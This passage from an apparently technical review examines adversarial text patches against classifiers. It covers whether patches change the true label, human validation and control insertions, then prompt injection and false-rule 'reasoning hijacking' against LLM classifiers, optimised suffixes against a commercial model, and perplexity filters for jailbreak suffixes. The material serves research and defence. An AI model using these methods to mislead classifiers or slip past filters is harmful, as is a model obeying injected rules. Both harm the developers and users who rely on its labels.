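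For spam, phishing and abuse, a better test is the harm that the text does. Spam that advertises pills still advertises them when it is padded with words typical of legitimate email. Adding friendly sentences to a threat rarely makes it harmless, although a sentence explaining that the threat is a quotation might. One added insult can make a polite message abusive. The correct label therefore nearly always stays the same when a patch hides harmful content, but it may change when a patch gets a harmless message blocked.

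The whole-text reading in premise 2 suits tasks where the label describes the document as it stands, such as sorting articles by topic or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It also suits sentiment classification when one sincere author wrote the whole text.

### Three test cases

Suppose a negative review reads "The plot drags and the two leads barely speak to each other", and someone adds "What a wonderful film, I loved every minute." On the host-author reading, the correct label is still "negative". On the whole-text reading, the text now contains two contradictory opinions of similar length, so if the only labels are "positive" and "negative", neither is clearly wrong. If the original review were 200 words of detailed complaints, most people would probably still call the whole text negative, and the two readings would agree.

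Added text is less likely to change the correct label when the label is a topic, because a topic label describes what most of the text is about. An article about interest rates with one added sentence about a football final is still a business article on either reading. The same is true of Liang and colleagues' aircraft entry with the added sentence about a film. Very short hosts are the exception, since an eight-word headline followed by a twelve-word sentence about football is mostly about football.

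The attacker's claim that the correct label stays the same is hardest to defend for entailment. In an example from *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024), the premise describes a woman in a purple shirt buying food from a street vendor, and the hypothesis becomes "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor". The classifier's answer changes from "entailment" to "contradiction". A person could ignore "nobody", read it as a clumsy denial, or find the sentence meaningless. The host-author reading helps little here because the hypothesis reports no one's opinion. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so the whole-text reading applies, and on that reading "contradiction" is at least arguable.

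Even a harmless-looking detail can change the correct label from "entailment" to "neutral". The premise supports "a woman makes a purchase", but not "a woman joyously makes a purchase". In contrast, if the premise rules out "the woman is asleep", it also rules out "the woman is asleep at home". So if an added detail changes the classifier's answer from "contradiction" to "neutral", the classifier has made a clear error, while a change from "entailment" to "neutral" may be correct.

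The results for individual words in that study fit this logic. Adding "nobody" to entailment pairs mostly changed the answer to "contradiction", while adding the random word "diners" mostly changed it to "neutral". Wallace and colleagues' triggers reduced accuracy least on contradiction pairs, where a changed answer is the best evidence of an error.

### How many film-review attacks survive the objection

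Roa and colleagues report both how often their patches changed the label and how many of the successful patches passed the VADER sentiment check. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attacked reviews on which the label changed and the patch did not express the opposite sentiment. For the paraphrasing version with Neural Chat and a threshold of 0.003, the results are

$$\text{negative reviews: } 0.562 \times 0.103 = 0.058$$

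$$\text{positive reviews: } 0.238 \times 0.429 = 0.102$$

The attack changed the classifier's label for 281 of the 500 negative reviews, but only about 29 of those patches passed the check. For positive reviews, it changed 119 labels, and about 51 of those patches passed. Negative reviews seemed more than twice as easy to attack, but they produced only about half as many label changes that passed the check.

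The same calculation for other versions gives these percentages of all attacked reviews:

| Version and language model | Candidates | Positive, label changed | Positive, also passed VADER | Negative, label changed | Negative, also passed VADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive with review as context, Llama 2 7B | top 20 | 89.0 | 21.0 | 92.0 | 0.6 |
| Paraphrasing, Neural Chat 7B | top 5 | 27.2 | 16.8 | 35.0 | 6.6 |
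| Paraphrasing, Neural Chat 7B | top 20 | 79.6 | 36.2 | 85.2 | 2.0 |
| Paraphrasing, Neural Chat 7B | threshold 0.003 | 23.8 | 10.2 | 56.2 | 5.8 |
| Paraphrasing, Mistral Instruct 7B | threshold 0.002 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 68.4 | 3.2 |

On negative IMDB reviews, no version without beam search exceeds 7% in the last column, regardless of its success rate. The version with the highest success rate, 92.0%, has the lowest figure in that column. The main effect of giving the search more freedom was more praise in the added text.

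These figures are rough because VADER measures sentiment crudely. It looks up words in a dictionary of sentiment scores and adjusts the total with rules, for example for negation and exclamation marks. One patch for a negative review begins "The quality is far from excellent!" The dictionary scores "excellent" as positive, and a rule that covers "not" might miss "far from". Such mistakes would make the last column too low.

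Other mistakes make the share of patches counted as preserving the sentiment too high. Counting a truly neutral patch is fair, but garbled words that aren't in the dictionary can also be rated neutral.

VADER also scored the patch alone, whereas the whole-text reading concerns the review and the patch together. A 50-token patch with some praise in it needn't turn a 220-token complaint into a positive review, so the share of real errors on negative reviews could be well above 5.8%. On the host-author reading, it is the full 56.2%. Narrowing this range would require people to read the attacked reviews. Three readers for each of the 400 successful attacks at this threshold would have meant only 1,200 judgements.

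### Distractors checked by people

Another approach is to build the patch so that it can't change the correct answer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) did this for question answering, where a model reads a paragraph and picks out the words that answer a question. It required that the added sentence not change the answer a person would give.

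Their main attack, AddSent, works in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces adjectives and nouns with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, giving "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
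3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or that answers the original question.

The attack then tries the approved sentences on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If no sentence was approved, it leaves the paragraph unchanged. A variant called AddOneSent picks an approved sentence at random without querying the model. Both attacks add the sentence to the end of the paragraph, because a sentence in the middle could change what a later "he" or "it" refers to.

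Two further variants add ten words chosen by a search, without any grammar. AddAny can use common words and words from the question, AddCommon only common words. The table gives the average F1 of four models, which here measures the overlap between the predicted and the correct answer, next to the score of people doing the same task:

| Added text | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
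| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested |

Across sixteen models, AddSent reduced the average from 75.4 to 36.4.

Much of the drop to 79.5 for people comes from the scoring. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of each question, each answered by a different group. If every group had a 5% chance of an ordinary slip, the chance of at least one slip in five would be 23%. AddOneSent doesn't select the worst result, and people lost only 3.4 points on it. When people went wrong only after the attack, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the models.

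Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found only one that could count as answering the question. In that sentence, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which means nearly the same thing. This is much better evidence than any of the sentiment studies offer that the added text leaves the correct label unchanged.

This method works because the answer to a factual question depends on one statement in the original text, and a sentence about a different company doesn't change that statement. Sentiment doesn't depend on a single statement, but part of the method still applies. The added sentence can express an opinion about something other than the review's subject, as in "My neighbour's documentary about bees was dreadful". A classifier that labels a positive film review negative because of that sentence has mistaken an opinion about the documentary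 for one about the reviewed film, and a few readers can confirm that the review is still positive.

### Building the requirement into the search

Hiring people to check whether each patch changes the correct label is expensive, so some researchers build an estimate of this into the search. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) attacked a fact-checking classifier that decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They first ran the usual gradient search for one-word triggers. They list the best three triggers for each of six label changes, and 8 of these 18 are negation words such as "nothing" and "nobody". Putting "nobody" in front of a supported claim may well make it false. They suspect that such reversals account for part of the attack's success, but they didn't test this separately.

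They then gave the search a second term. Their abstract describes it as an entailment loss, but according to the method section it comes from a model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. For each candidate word, the search estimates

$$0.6\,(e_w - e)\cdot g \;+\; 0.4\,(o_w - o)\cdot g'$$

and prefers low values. The first product is the estimated change in the fact-checker's loss on the wrong label, as in the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues. The second is the same estimate for the similarity model, whose loss is lowest when the claim with the trigger means the same as the claim without it.

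Suppose "nobody" changes the two losses by −2.0 and +1.5, and "investors" changes them by −1.2 and +0.1. The weighted totals are −0.60 and −0.68, so the search picks "investors", although "nobody" has a larger effect on the fact-checker. If "nobody" changed the first loss by −3.0 instead, its total would be −1.20 and the search would pick it. The second term therefore makes the search less likely to pick reversals, but it can still pick them.

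The effect on the fact-checker's F1 was large:

| Claims attacked | No trigger | First term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 |
| Supported claims, attacked to get "refuted" | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |

The attack did about 60% less damage overall, and nearly three-quarters less on supported claims that it tried to flip to "refuted". Some of this drop may have come from the similarity model rejecting legitimate triggers, so it doesn't measure how many flips were invalid. But it is consistent with the suspicion that the near-zero scores depended on reversing the claim.

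Some of the remaining triggers also change the claim's meaning. According to the main text, negation words fell from 8 of 18 triggers to one, but the appendix lists two, "never" and "didn". "Never" alone still reduced F1 to 0.048. Its average similarity score was 4.27, almost the same as the 4.29 for "nothing" in the original search, so a similarity threshold would not have separated them. "Only" appears in both lists and is not counted as a negation, but adding it to "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" produces a different claim.

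Atanasova and colleagues did use an entailment model at a later stage, where GPT-2 wrote new claims containing the triggers and the entailment model discarded those that didn't have the intended label. When people labelled 312 of the generated claims, their answers matched the intended label with an F1 of only 0.59. A third person had to settle the cases where the two annotators disagreed. The annotators' agreement on the label was only 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is too low for a program to enforce the label reliably.

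A simpler safeguard is a list of forbidden words. For an attack on topic labels, the attacker bans words that name or strongly suggest the target topic. A patch meant to make a classifier label an aircraft entry as a film then can't contain "film", "actor" or "director". The list takes almost no effort to apply and removes the most obvious giveaways, but "Cameron Crowe" and "sequel" would get through. A list can also be too strict. One that bans sentiment words would exclude "dreadful" from the sentence about the bee documentary, even though the word doesn't affect the correct label for the film under review.

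### Asking people what they read

Human evaluation can test this more directly if raters are asked about the label, but Morris and colleagues asked about meaning. For each attack and dataset, ten crowdworkers compared 100 texts from successful attacks with the originals and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set.

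"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" warns against asking people whether two texts are "similar", because they tend to say yes when most of the words match. One of TextFooler's changes turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Next they tightened TextFooler's automatic limits until crowdworkers agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the text's meaning. The attack now required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each original word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the original and altered texts. It also rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. Its success rate against BERT classifiers fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. On each of the five datasets, it fell by 71 to 88 percentage points.

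Morris and colleagues also found that GeneticAttack's search was slightly better than TextFooler's under the same limits. TextFooler's higher published success rate had come from looser limits. Two patch attacks are just as hard to compare if only one is allowed to insert text that insults the film being reviewed.

Asking people whether the added text changes a review's meaning doesn't suit patches. "We saw it on Tuesday" changes the meaning because it adds a fact, but it doesn't make the review more positive or negative. People should instead label the complete attacked text without knowing the original label.

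In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative, including original reviews and versions altered by nine word-level attacks. People gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the attacked ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 points of the 28% disagreement that the paper emphasises, because people also chose a different label for 11% of the unaltered texts.

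People gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts but only 55.4% of those from BAE and CLARE, where guessing would give 50%. Both BAE and CLARE choose words that a language model rates as likely in context, and "dull" is as likely as "delightful" in most sentences about films. A language model that writes whole patches can also change the opinion in a text unless another constraint preserves it.

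Other estimates vary widely:

- In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), a paraphrasing model kept the correct label every time before training against a classifier and 59% of the time afterwards. A competing attack managed 50%.
- Human checks in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) found that only 11% of attacked texts kept their meaning, although automatic scores were much higher. The texts averaged six sentences, so most of a text could stay the same while one sentence changed its meaning.
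- *TextShield* (2023) describes a check of 200 attacked sentences in which the correct label mostly stayed the same.

Some of this spread comes from differences between the attacks, and some from differences in the instructions, the annotators and their strictness. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward* notes that there is no standard procedure.

*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) cites the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) for the much-quoted finding that around 90% of attacked texts are invalid or ambiguous. According to the benchmark's appendix, automatic filters made the largest cut, removing 60% to 80% of the texts because they had too many changed words or failed to fool other models. Neither reason shows that a label changed. Of the remaining texts, 30% to 40% were removed because human annotators disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. These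 are still large shares of the texts that passed the automatic filters.

None of these labelling studies tested patches written by a language model, so their percentages can't simply replace VADER's in the calculation above.

### The control insertions a study needs

Human labels show whether the patch changed the correct answer. They don't show why the classifier changed its answer, which requires control insertions. Three kinds are useful for sentiment:

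| Control | Example | What a high success rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | "We saw it on Tuesday evening." | Extra text alone disturbs the classifier |
| Random text of equal length | Words drawn from a dictionary | The classifier is unstable on odd input, so the search may add little |
| Plain sentence of the opposite class | "This is a bad film." | The classifier responds to stated opinions |

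The control phrases should all have the same number of tokens as the patch and go in the same position. The researcher has to choose them without consulting the classifier and report the average over many draws, because picking the most damaging of 256 random phrases is already an attack. Jia and Liang's AddCommon is not a control either, because it uses a search to choose the common words it adds.

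Suppose a patch changes the classifier's label for 50% of positive reviews, while neutral text changes 2%, random text changes 6%, and "This is a bad film", extended to the same length, changes 45%. The search has then found a patch that does little more than an ordinary complaint. If the complaint changed only 10%, the patch would be exploiting something else in the classifier. Arockiaraj and colleagues' "bad bad bad" is a control like the complaint, and it had much of the effect of their optimised trigger.

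A study also needs human labels for the opposite-class control, since a high success rate there doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is at fault. For entailment, a simple control would be to put "It is not true that" before the hypothesis. This should turn every entailment pair into a contradiction, so a classifier that still outputs "entailment" would be wrong.

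## Classifiers built on large language models

Most of the targets so far were networks trained for one task, but a general language model can classify documents without such training. The developer gives the model the document and a question, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", and a program converts the model's answer into a label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) calls this a zero-shot classifier.

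Papers use the term "large language model" loosely. In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024), for example, it refers to BERT and four related networks, all trained in advance to classify film reviews. Here it means a general model that receives its task as part of the input. The label then depends on the question $q$ as well as the document, so the classifier's output on an attacked text is

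$$f(q,\; x \oplus_i p)$$

The attacker still controls only the patch $p$. The question belongs to the developer.

### Evidence, cue or instruction

Suppose the document is a positive film review and the question asks for its sentiment. Added text can affect the answer in three ways:

- **Evidence.** "I regretted buying a ticket" expresses an opinion about the film and may change the correct label.
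- **Misleading cue.** A remark about the weather has no bearing on the answer but may still shift the model's probabilities.
- **Instruction.** The text may tell the model to answer "negative". A BERT classifier can't carry out an instruction, but a general language model has learned to follow them and may obey.

Prompt injection means putting instructions into a document in the hope that a model will follow them. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) explain in *Reasoning Hijacking* that this can work because a standard language model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as a single sequence of tokens, and can't reliably distinguish which part has authority. Prompt injection can do more than change a label. In one of their examples, text hidden in an email makes an email assistant leak the user's data.

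A short prompt injection that only changes the label is also a text patch, because a positive review is still positive after someone adds a request to call it negative. The patches in the earlier sections contain no commands, so a model can't resist them just by not following instructions in documents.

### Injections that name a label

The simplest injection asks for the wrong label by name. Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, added one such sentence to the end of each of 200 IMDb reviews, half of them positive. They recorded results for nine models and also tested a defence that renames the labels. The table gives accuracy in percent:

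| Model | No injection | Injection | Injection, with examples | Injection, sentiment aliases (average) | Injection, best alias pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 47.5 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 85.0 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 82.5 | 89.0 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 89.0 | 67.5 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (1B) | 73.0 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 59.3 |
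| mistral-large | 90.5 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 78.0 | 82.7 |
| mistral-small | 91.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| Gemma3 | 87.0 | 69.5 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 81.4 |
| Gemma3 (12B) | 89.5 | 71.5 | 85.2 | 81.3 | 89.5 |

Every model became less accurate, but by very different amounts. Assuming the reviews a model misclassified before the injection stayed wrong, the injection succeeded on about 49% of the reviews that GPT-5 had classified correctly and 6% of those that GPT-4o had. GPT-5 is the newer model, so newer models are not always harder to inject. However, this comparison used only one injected sentence, and the run logs and individual answers no longer exist. Li and Shan can't confirm which versions of the models produced the results.

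The defence includes two to eight labelled reviews in the prompt as examples, but replaces the labels "positive" and "negative" with aliases such as "good" and "bad". The model answers with an alias, and a program translates it back. An injected request for "negative" therefore no longer matches a possible answer. An attacker who knows the aliases could request an alias instead, but Li and Shan didn't test this.

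According to the abstract of the February 2026 version, the defence restored part of the lost accuracy for every model. This is true if the baseline is the attacked model without examples, because the best alias pair gives higher accuracy in all nine rows. But the defence adds examples as well as aliases. For GPT-4o-mini under injection, adding examples with the original labels raised accuracy from 82.5% to 89.0%, but replacing those labels with sentiment-related aliases lowered it to 83.1%.

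A later revision therefore compares the aliases with the original labels, using examples in both cases. On average, the four sentiment-related alias pairs did better than the original labels for only three models: GPT-5, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.2. At least one of the eight pairs tested did better for seven models, but Li and Shan identified the best pair after seeing the results. Unrelated aliases, such as "cat" and "dog", did worse on average than the original labels for every model. With punctuation marks as labels, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 1.9%.

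Even where aliases raised accuracy, they may not have weakened the injection. Let $C$ be accuracy without the injection and $L$ the accuracy lost to it, both with examples in the prompt. The gain from switching to an alias pair is

$$(C_{\text{alias}} - C_{\text{original}}) + (L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{alias}})$$

The first bracket is positive if the new labels make the task easier, and only the second bracket measures protection. LLaMA 3.2 gained about 8 points with sentiment-related aliases, but nobody recorded its accuracy with examples and no injection, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from protection.

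### False rules instead of a command

A document can also influence the classifier through claims about the task itself. The attack in *Reasoning Hijacking* adds false rules for choosing a label, such as "only emails with links count as spam." A spam message without links then seems legitimate. By definition, the attack leaves the developer's instruction unchanged and changes the model's answer without directly commanding a label or a new task.

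Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic comments, film reviews and spam. Another language model wrote the added text. These are the success rates in percent against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with no defence:

| Added text | Average tokens | Toxic comments | Negative reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore the instructions | 18 | 20.5 | 9.1 | 41.7 |
| Several injection techniques combined | 29 | 55.2 | 13.8 | 100.0 |
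| Gradual change of topic, then a command | 401 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| False rules alone | 55 | 61.6 | 35.3 | 59.2 |
| False rules with a worked argument | 200 | 89.9 | 78.2 | 92.7 |

The false rules did better than short commands in most cases, but not better than the longest injection. A defensive instruction in the developer's prompt also weakened them less. On spam, that instruction reduced the success rate of the combined injection from 100% to 64.2%, and that of the false rules with an argument from 92.7% to 86.9%.

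The worked argument ends with an incorrect classification of the document, but it contains no instruction to give that answer. A spam message with this text added is still spam, but a person would find it odd for an email to explain how to classify emails.

### Common injections against Jev

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each answer option the developer has specified and generates no text. It receives the question and the document in separate fields. *FlipJev* (October 2026) reports attacks on it using both common injections and optimised suffixes.

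To test injections, the researchers asked Jev whether an email mentions a machine learning course. They tried direct requests for the wrong answer, orders to ignore earlier instructions, false corrections and a forged copy of Jev's output. They compared each attacked email with a clean version and with a control of similar form. In 10,240 paired tests, no injection changed a correct answer.

That total counts repeated queries and four versions of the question separately. The experiment's design implies about 960 different attacked emails, all for one task. The researchers also tried five common injections on documents from nine other datasets, and again no answer changed. In one test, a request for a particular label lowered Jev's confidence in the correct answer by 8 points on average when it was in the developer's question, but it had almost no effect in the email. Jev seems to treat the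 two fields differently, as its design intends.

### One suffix for many documents

The optimised suffixes were far more effective. For each of the nine datasets, the researchers used ten documents to find one suffix, then added it to documents not used in the search. Jev had correctly answered "yes" for all of these documents with a probability of at least 0.8. The researchers queried Jev ten times on each attacked document and counted a change only if most of the answers were wrong.

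| Documents | Question | Average tokens | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | About a person? | 15 | 17 of 30 |
| News | About sports? | 50 | 3 of 30 |
| Encyclopedia entries | About a company? | 66 | 19 of 30 |
| Community questions | About sports? | 86 | 10 of 30 |
| Patent abstracts | About chemistry or metallurgy? | 109 | 20 of 30 |
| Paper abstracts | About computer science? | 261 | 3 of 30 |
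| Forum posts | About space or astronomy? | 283 | 10 of 24 |
| Court decisions | About the ban on torture? | 2,163 | 17 of 30 |
| Full papers | About computer science? | 2,831 | 15 of 30 |

In total, the suffixes changed 114 of 264 answers (43%). Each was 10 to 27 tokens long, about 0.5% of a full paper or court decision, so a long document gave no clear protection.

Like the triggers for small classifiers, some suffixes worked on other tasks. The suffix found on full papers changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, each tested on 20 documents, but the average across all 72 combinations of a suffix with another dataset was only 18%.

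Suffixes made for a single document did worse overall, changing 58 of 180 answers (32%). Each of those searches had a smaller budget, and the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out, so the difference doesn't show that universal suffixes are inherently stronger.

### Why the design is stronger

Two features make these results easier to interpret than most of the sentiment results. The first is a list of forbidden words, the safeguard described for topic labels. For instance, a suffix for the sports question can't contain "team", "league" or "coach".

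The direction of the attack also helps keep the correct answer unchanged. Every suffix tries to change "yes" to "no", and a few words that never mention the subject can hardly stop an article about sports from being about sports. The rule does allow words such as "no" and "false", and eight of the nine suffixes contain one, so a suffix can hint at the wrong answer without making it correct.

The rule can't ensure that a suffix leaves the correct label unchanged on sentiment tasks, so the researchers excluded IMDB from their totals. A suffix found on IMDB changed 13 of 30 answers, but some of the new answers might be correct.

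The second feature is a control insertion, a short neutral note that changed no answers when added to the same 264 documents. So extra text at the end of a document is not enough to change Jev's answers. The note alone couldn't rule out that any strange string would work, but two other comparisons make that unlikely. The researchers shuffled the words of each suffix, which kept its vocabulary and approximate length, and no answers changed. The unoptimised phrase that started each search also changed none. In that round of tests, the original suffixes changed 122 answers, slightly more than before because Jev's probabilities vary a little between identical queries.

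### Whether the suffixes act as instructions

The shuffling test also suggests that the suffixes don't work as instructions. A model that follows an instruction should also follow a reworded version, but removing or replacing individual words in the suffixes reduced the success rate from 46% to 4% or less.

A second test added a warning to the developer's question that told Jev to treat the document as untrusted and not to follow instructions in it. If the suffixes worked as instructions, the warning should have weakened them. Instead, the number of changed answers rose from 122 to 155. It fell from 42 to 7 on four datasets but rose from 80 to 148 on the other five. The researchers attribute the rise to words that the warning happened to share with the suffixes.

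The suffixes' effect also depended on the form of the question. On the same five datasets, they changed many of Jev's answers to a yes/no question but none of its choices between named options. An instruction in the document should have affected both. A new search against the named-options form found suffixes that worked on it, so changing the form doesn't remove the weakness.

The researchers conclude that the suffixes act as misleading surface patterns rather than prompt injections. The results of all three tests fit this conclusion on the five datasets, but it is less certain on the other four, where the warning helped.

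Most of the suffixes are strings of loosely connected words that don't read as natural text. Several include stray brackets or symbols, and two contain invisible characters. One is close to an ordinary phrase, but it would still look out of place at the end of an encyclopedia entry. *FlipJev* is therefore good evidence that short additions can cause real errors, but not that fluent ones can.

### Natural sentences

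*JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested fluent additions. A language model wrote up to four background sentences for each item and was told to make a particular wrong option seem more plausible while keeping the original answer correct. In one example, Jev gave the correct answer to a question about climate ethics a probability of 0.97. After a related sentence about future generations was added, it chose the wrong option with a probability of 0.54.

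The targets were Jev and three small models: OpenSourceJev, which imitates Jev's interface, Von, and Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the share of correct decisions, in percent, that changed to the chosen wrong option:

| Model | Correct decisions | One neutral sentence | One sentence favouring the wrong option | Up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 508 | 2.2 | 16.9 | 61.4 |
| OpenSourceJev | 328 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 72.6 |
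| Von | 328 | 7.6 | 21.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 285 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 64.9 |

The fairest comparison is between the two single-sentence columns. For Jev, a sentence written to favour the wrong option was nearly eight times as effective as a neutral one, so the sentence's content clearly mattered.

The last column is harder to compare with the neutral control, which had only one attempt. If every neutral sentence had an independent 2.2% chance of changing Jev's decision, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts would be

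$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^{64} \approx 0.76$$

The real figure would be lower, because some decisions are much harder to change than others, but nobody measured it. Making many attempts did help, since writing up to 64 sentences changed 48.0% of Jev's decisions even without building on earlier results.

The human check is stronger than in most earlier work. Three annotators judged 250 successful additions, mixed with 100 unsuccessful ones, without knowing which were which. By majority vote, 91.6% of the successful additions were natural, left the original answer correct and added no decisive evidence for another answer. If that share also holds for Jev's results, about 56% of its decisions changed in error. But the annotators judged whether a stated answer was still correct, and agreeing with a stated answer is easier than answering from scratch. Some of the questions are also at graduate level.

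Most of these tasks are multiple-choice questions, not document classification. Some include a passage, such as a legal task in which the model reads the facts of a case and picks the most plausible next argument. Jev's decisions changed least often there, 40% of the time.

In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use full access to a model to find an effective suffix, then have another language model rewrite it as fluent prose. They report success rates of 84.5% to 93.4% on four financial sentiment classifiers, three of them BERT-type networks. They also attacked stock-prediction programs built on general language models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the accuracy of one that used Qwen3-8B fell from 0.89 to 0.36.

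The paper gives a success rate of 0.53 for that program, which is the drop in accuracy. The rate would be about 0.60 as a share of the predictions that were correct before the attack. The more serious problem is that the main comparison includes only other attacks and no control insertion. A fluent sentence added to a report of falling earnings might contain good news, and an ordinary sentence of good news might have had much the same effect.

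### Untested models

None of these studies tested a text patch that contains no command on a current frontier model. GPT-5 is the best-known general model among the targets, but it dates from 2025, and Li and Shan tested it only with a direct request for the wrong label. *Reasoning Hijacking* covers open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Jev is a current commercial product, but it returns probabilities without generating text. A larger model that works through a document before answering might ignore a meaningless suffix, but it is unknown how it would respond to a fluent, relevant sentence.

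## Whether filters and readers notice a patch

A text patch may be detectable because a language model assigns it a low probability, because a reader finds it out of place, or because it has an unusual effect on the classifier. A patch can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". A filter that discards improbable text would remove the misspelled sentence before the one that reverses the opinion, although most readers would forgive the misspelling.

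Text can also have low perplexity but seem odd to a reader. The paraphrasing attack by Roa and colleagues adds a reworded version of the review to its end. Repetition is easy for a language model to predict, but a reader may find it odd that the review makes every point twice. The patches also stop at exactly 50 tokens, so some break off mid-sentence. One successful patch ends with "regards the quality of this". Perplexity depends only on the tokens present, so a missing ending doesn't raise it.

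### How a perplexity filter works

A perplexity filter flags any incoming text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested such filters against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a chat model comply with requests it normally refuses. The attack added a 20-token suffix to each harmful request. The attack selected these tokens only for their effect on the model, so the suffixes were mostly gibberish.

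The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unattacked request in their dataset, so the filter flagged none of those requests. At most 1% of the requests with suffixes got past it.

The same threshold worked less well on everyday instructions from a different dataset, where the filter flagged 6% on average although none contained an attack. Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 reviews contain a patch, and the filter catches all ten but also flags 6% of the rest, it raises about 609 alarms, of which fewer than 2% are real. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest passing flagged texts on to other defences instead of discarding them.

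### A short patch in a long document

A filter that reads the whole document can miss a very improbable patch because the host dilutes it. For a host of $n$ tokens followed by a patch of $m$ tokens, the logarithm of the total perplexity is a weighted average:

$$\ln \text{PPL} = \frac{n \ln \text{PPL}_{\text{host}} + m \ln \text{PPL}_{\text{patch}}}{n+m}$$

Suppose a film review has a perplexity of 40 and the patch is ten tokens of near-gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000. Adding the patch raises the perplexity of the whole text to about 178 if the review is 27 tokens long, but only to about 51, which is unremarkable for a film review, if it is 220 tokens long.

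Jain and colleagues also tried a windowed filter, which divides the text into chunks of ten tokens and flags the text if any chunk is too improbable. If the patch in this example fills one chunk exactly, that chunk has a perplexity of 10,000. If the patch is split evenly between two chunks, each has a perplexity of only $\sqrt{40 \times 10{,}000} \approx 632$. A sliding window avoids this problem by moving one token at a time, so one position always covers the ten-token patch exactly.

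Short stretches of ordinary text vary a lot, however. Ten tokens can be mostly a foreign name or a film title, so a windowed filter needs a higher threshold or will raise more false alarms. In a test by Jain and colleagues, the windowed filter flagged 9% of everyday instructions on average across five models, and 16% for one of them.

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes with low perplexity. When Jain and colleagues gave perplexity a weight of 10% in the search, the suffixes almost always passed the whole-text filter. The windowed filter still caught most of them, letting through 17% of 20-token suffixes, 32% of 10-token suffixes and 27% of 5-token suffixes. The jailbreaks also worked less often, because the search couldn't find suffixes that were both fluent and effective. These results are weaker evidence against patches written by a language model, because that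 kind of search starts from fluent text.

### Thresholds set by the strangest clean text

Roa and colleagues used the same rule, setting each threshold at the highest GPT-2 perplexity of any clean review. The thresholds were 1,184 for IMDB and 140,302 for Rotten Tomatoes.

The Rotten Tomatoes threshold excludes almost nothing that resembles language, so passing it is weak evidence about a patch. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000 on any text. The threshold is nearly three times that. All the successful patches on Rotten Tomatoes passed, and the highest average perplexity in those experiments was 1,020, less than 1% of the threshold.

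A maximum depends on a single text, and adding more clean texts can only raise it. Rotten Tomatoes reviews are short, so one strange word can give a review an extreme value. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, also found that many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were very short. Foreign words, code, mathematics and misspellings contributed to the high perplexities too.

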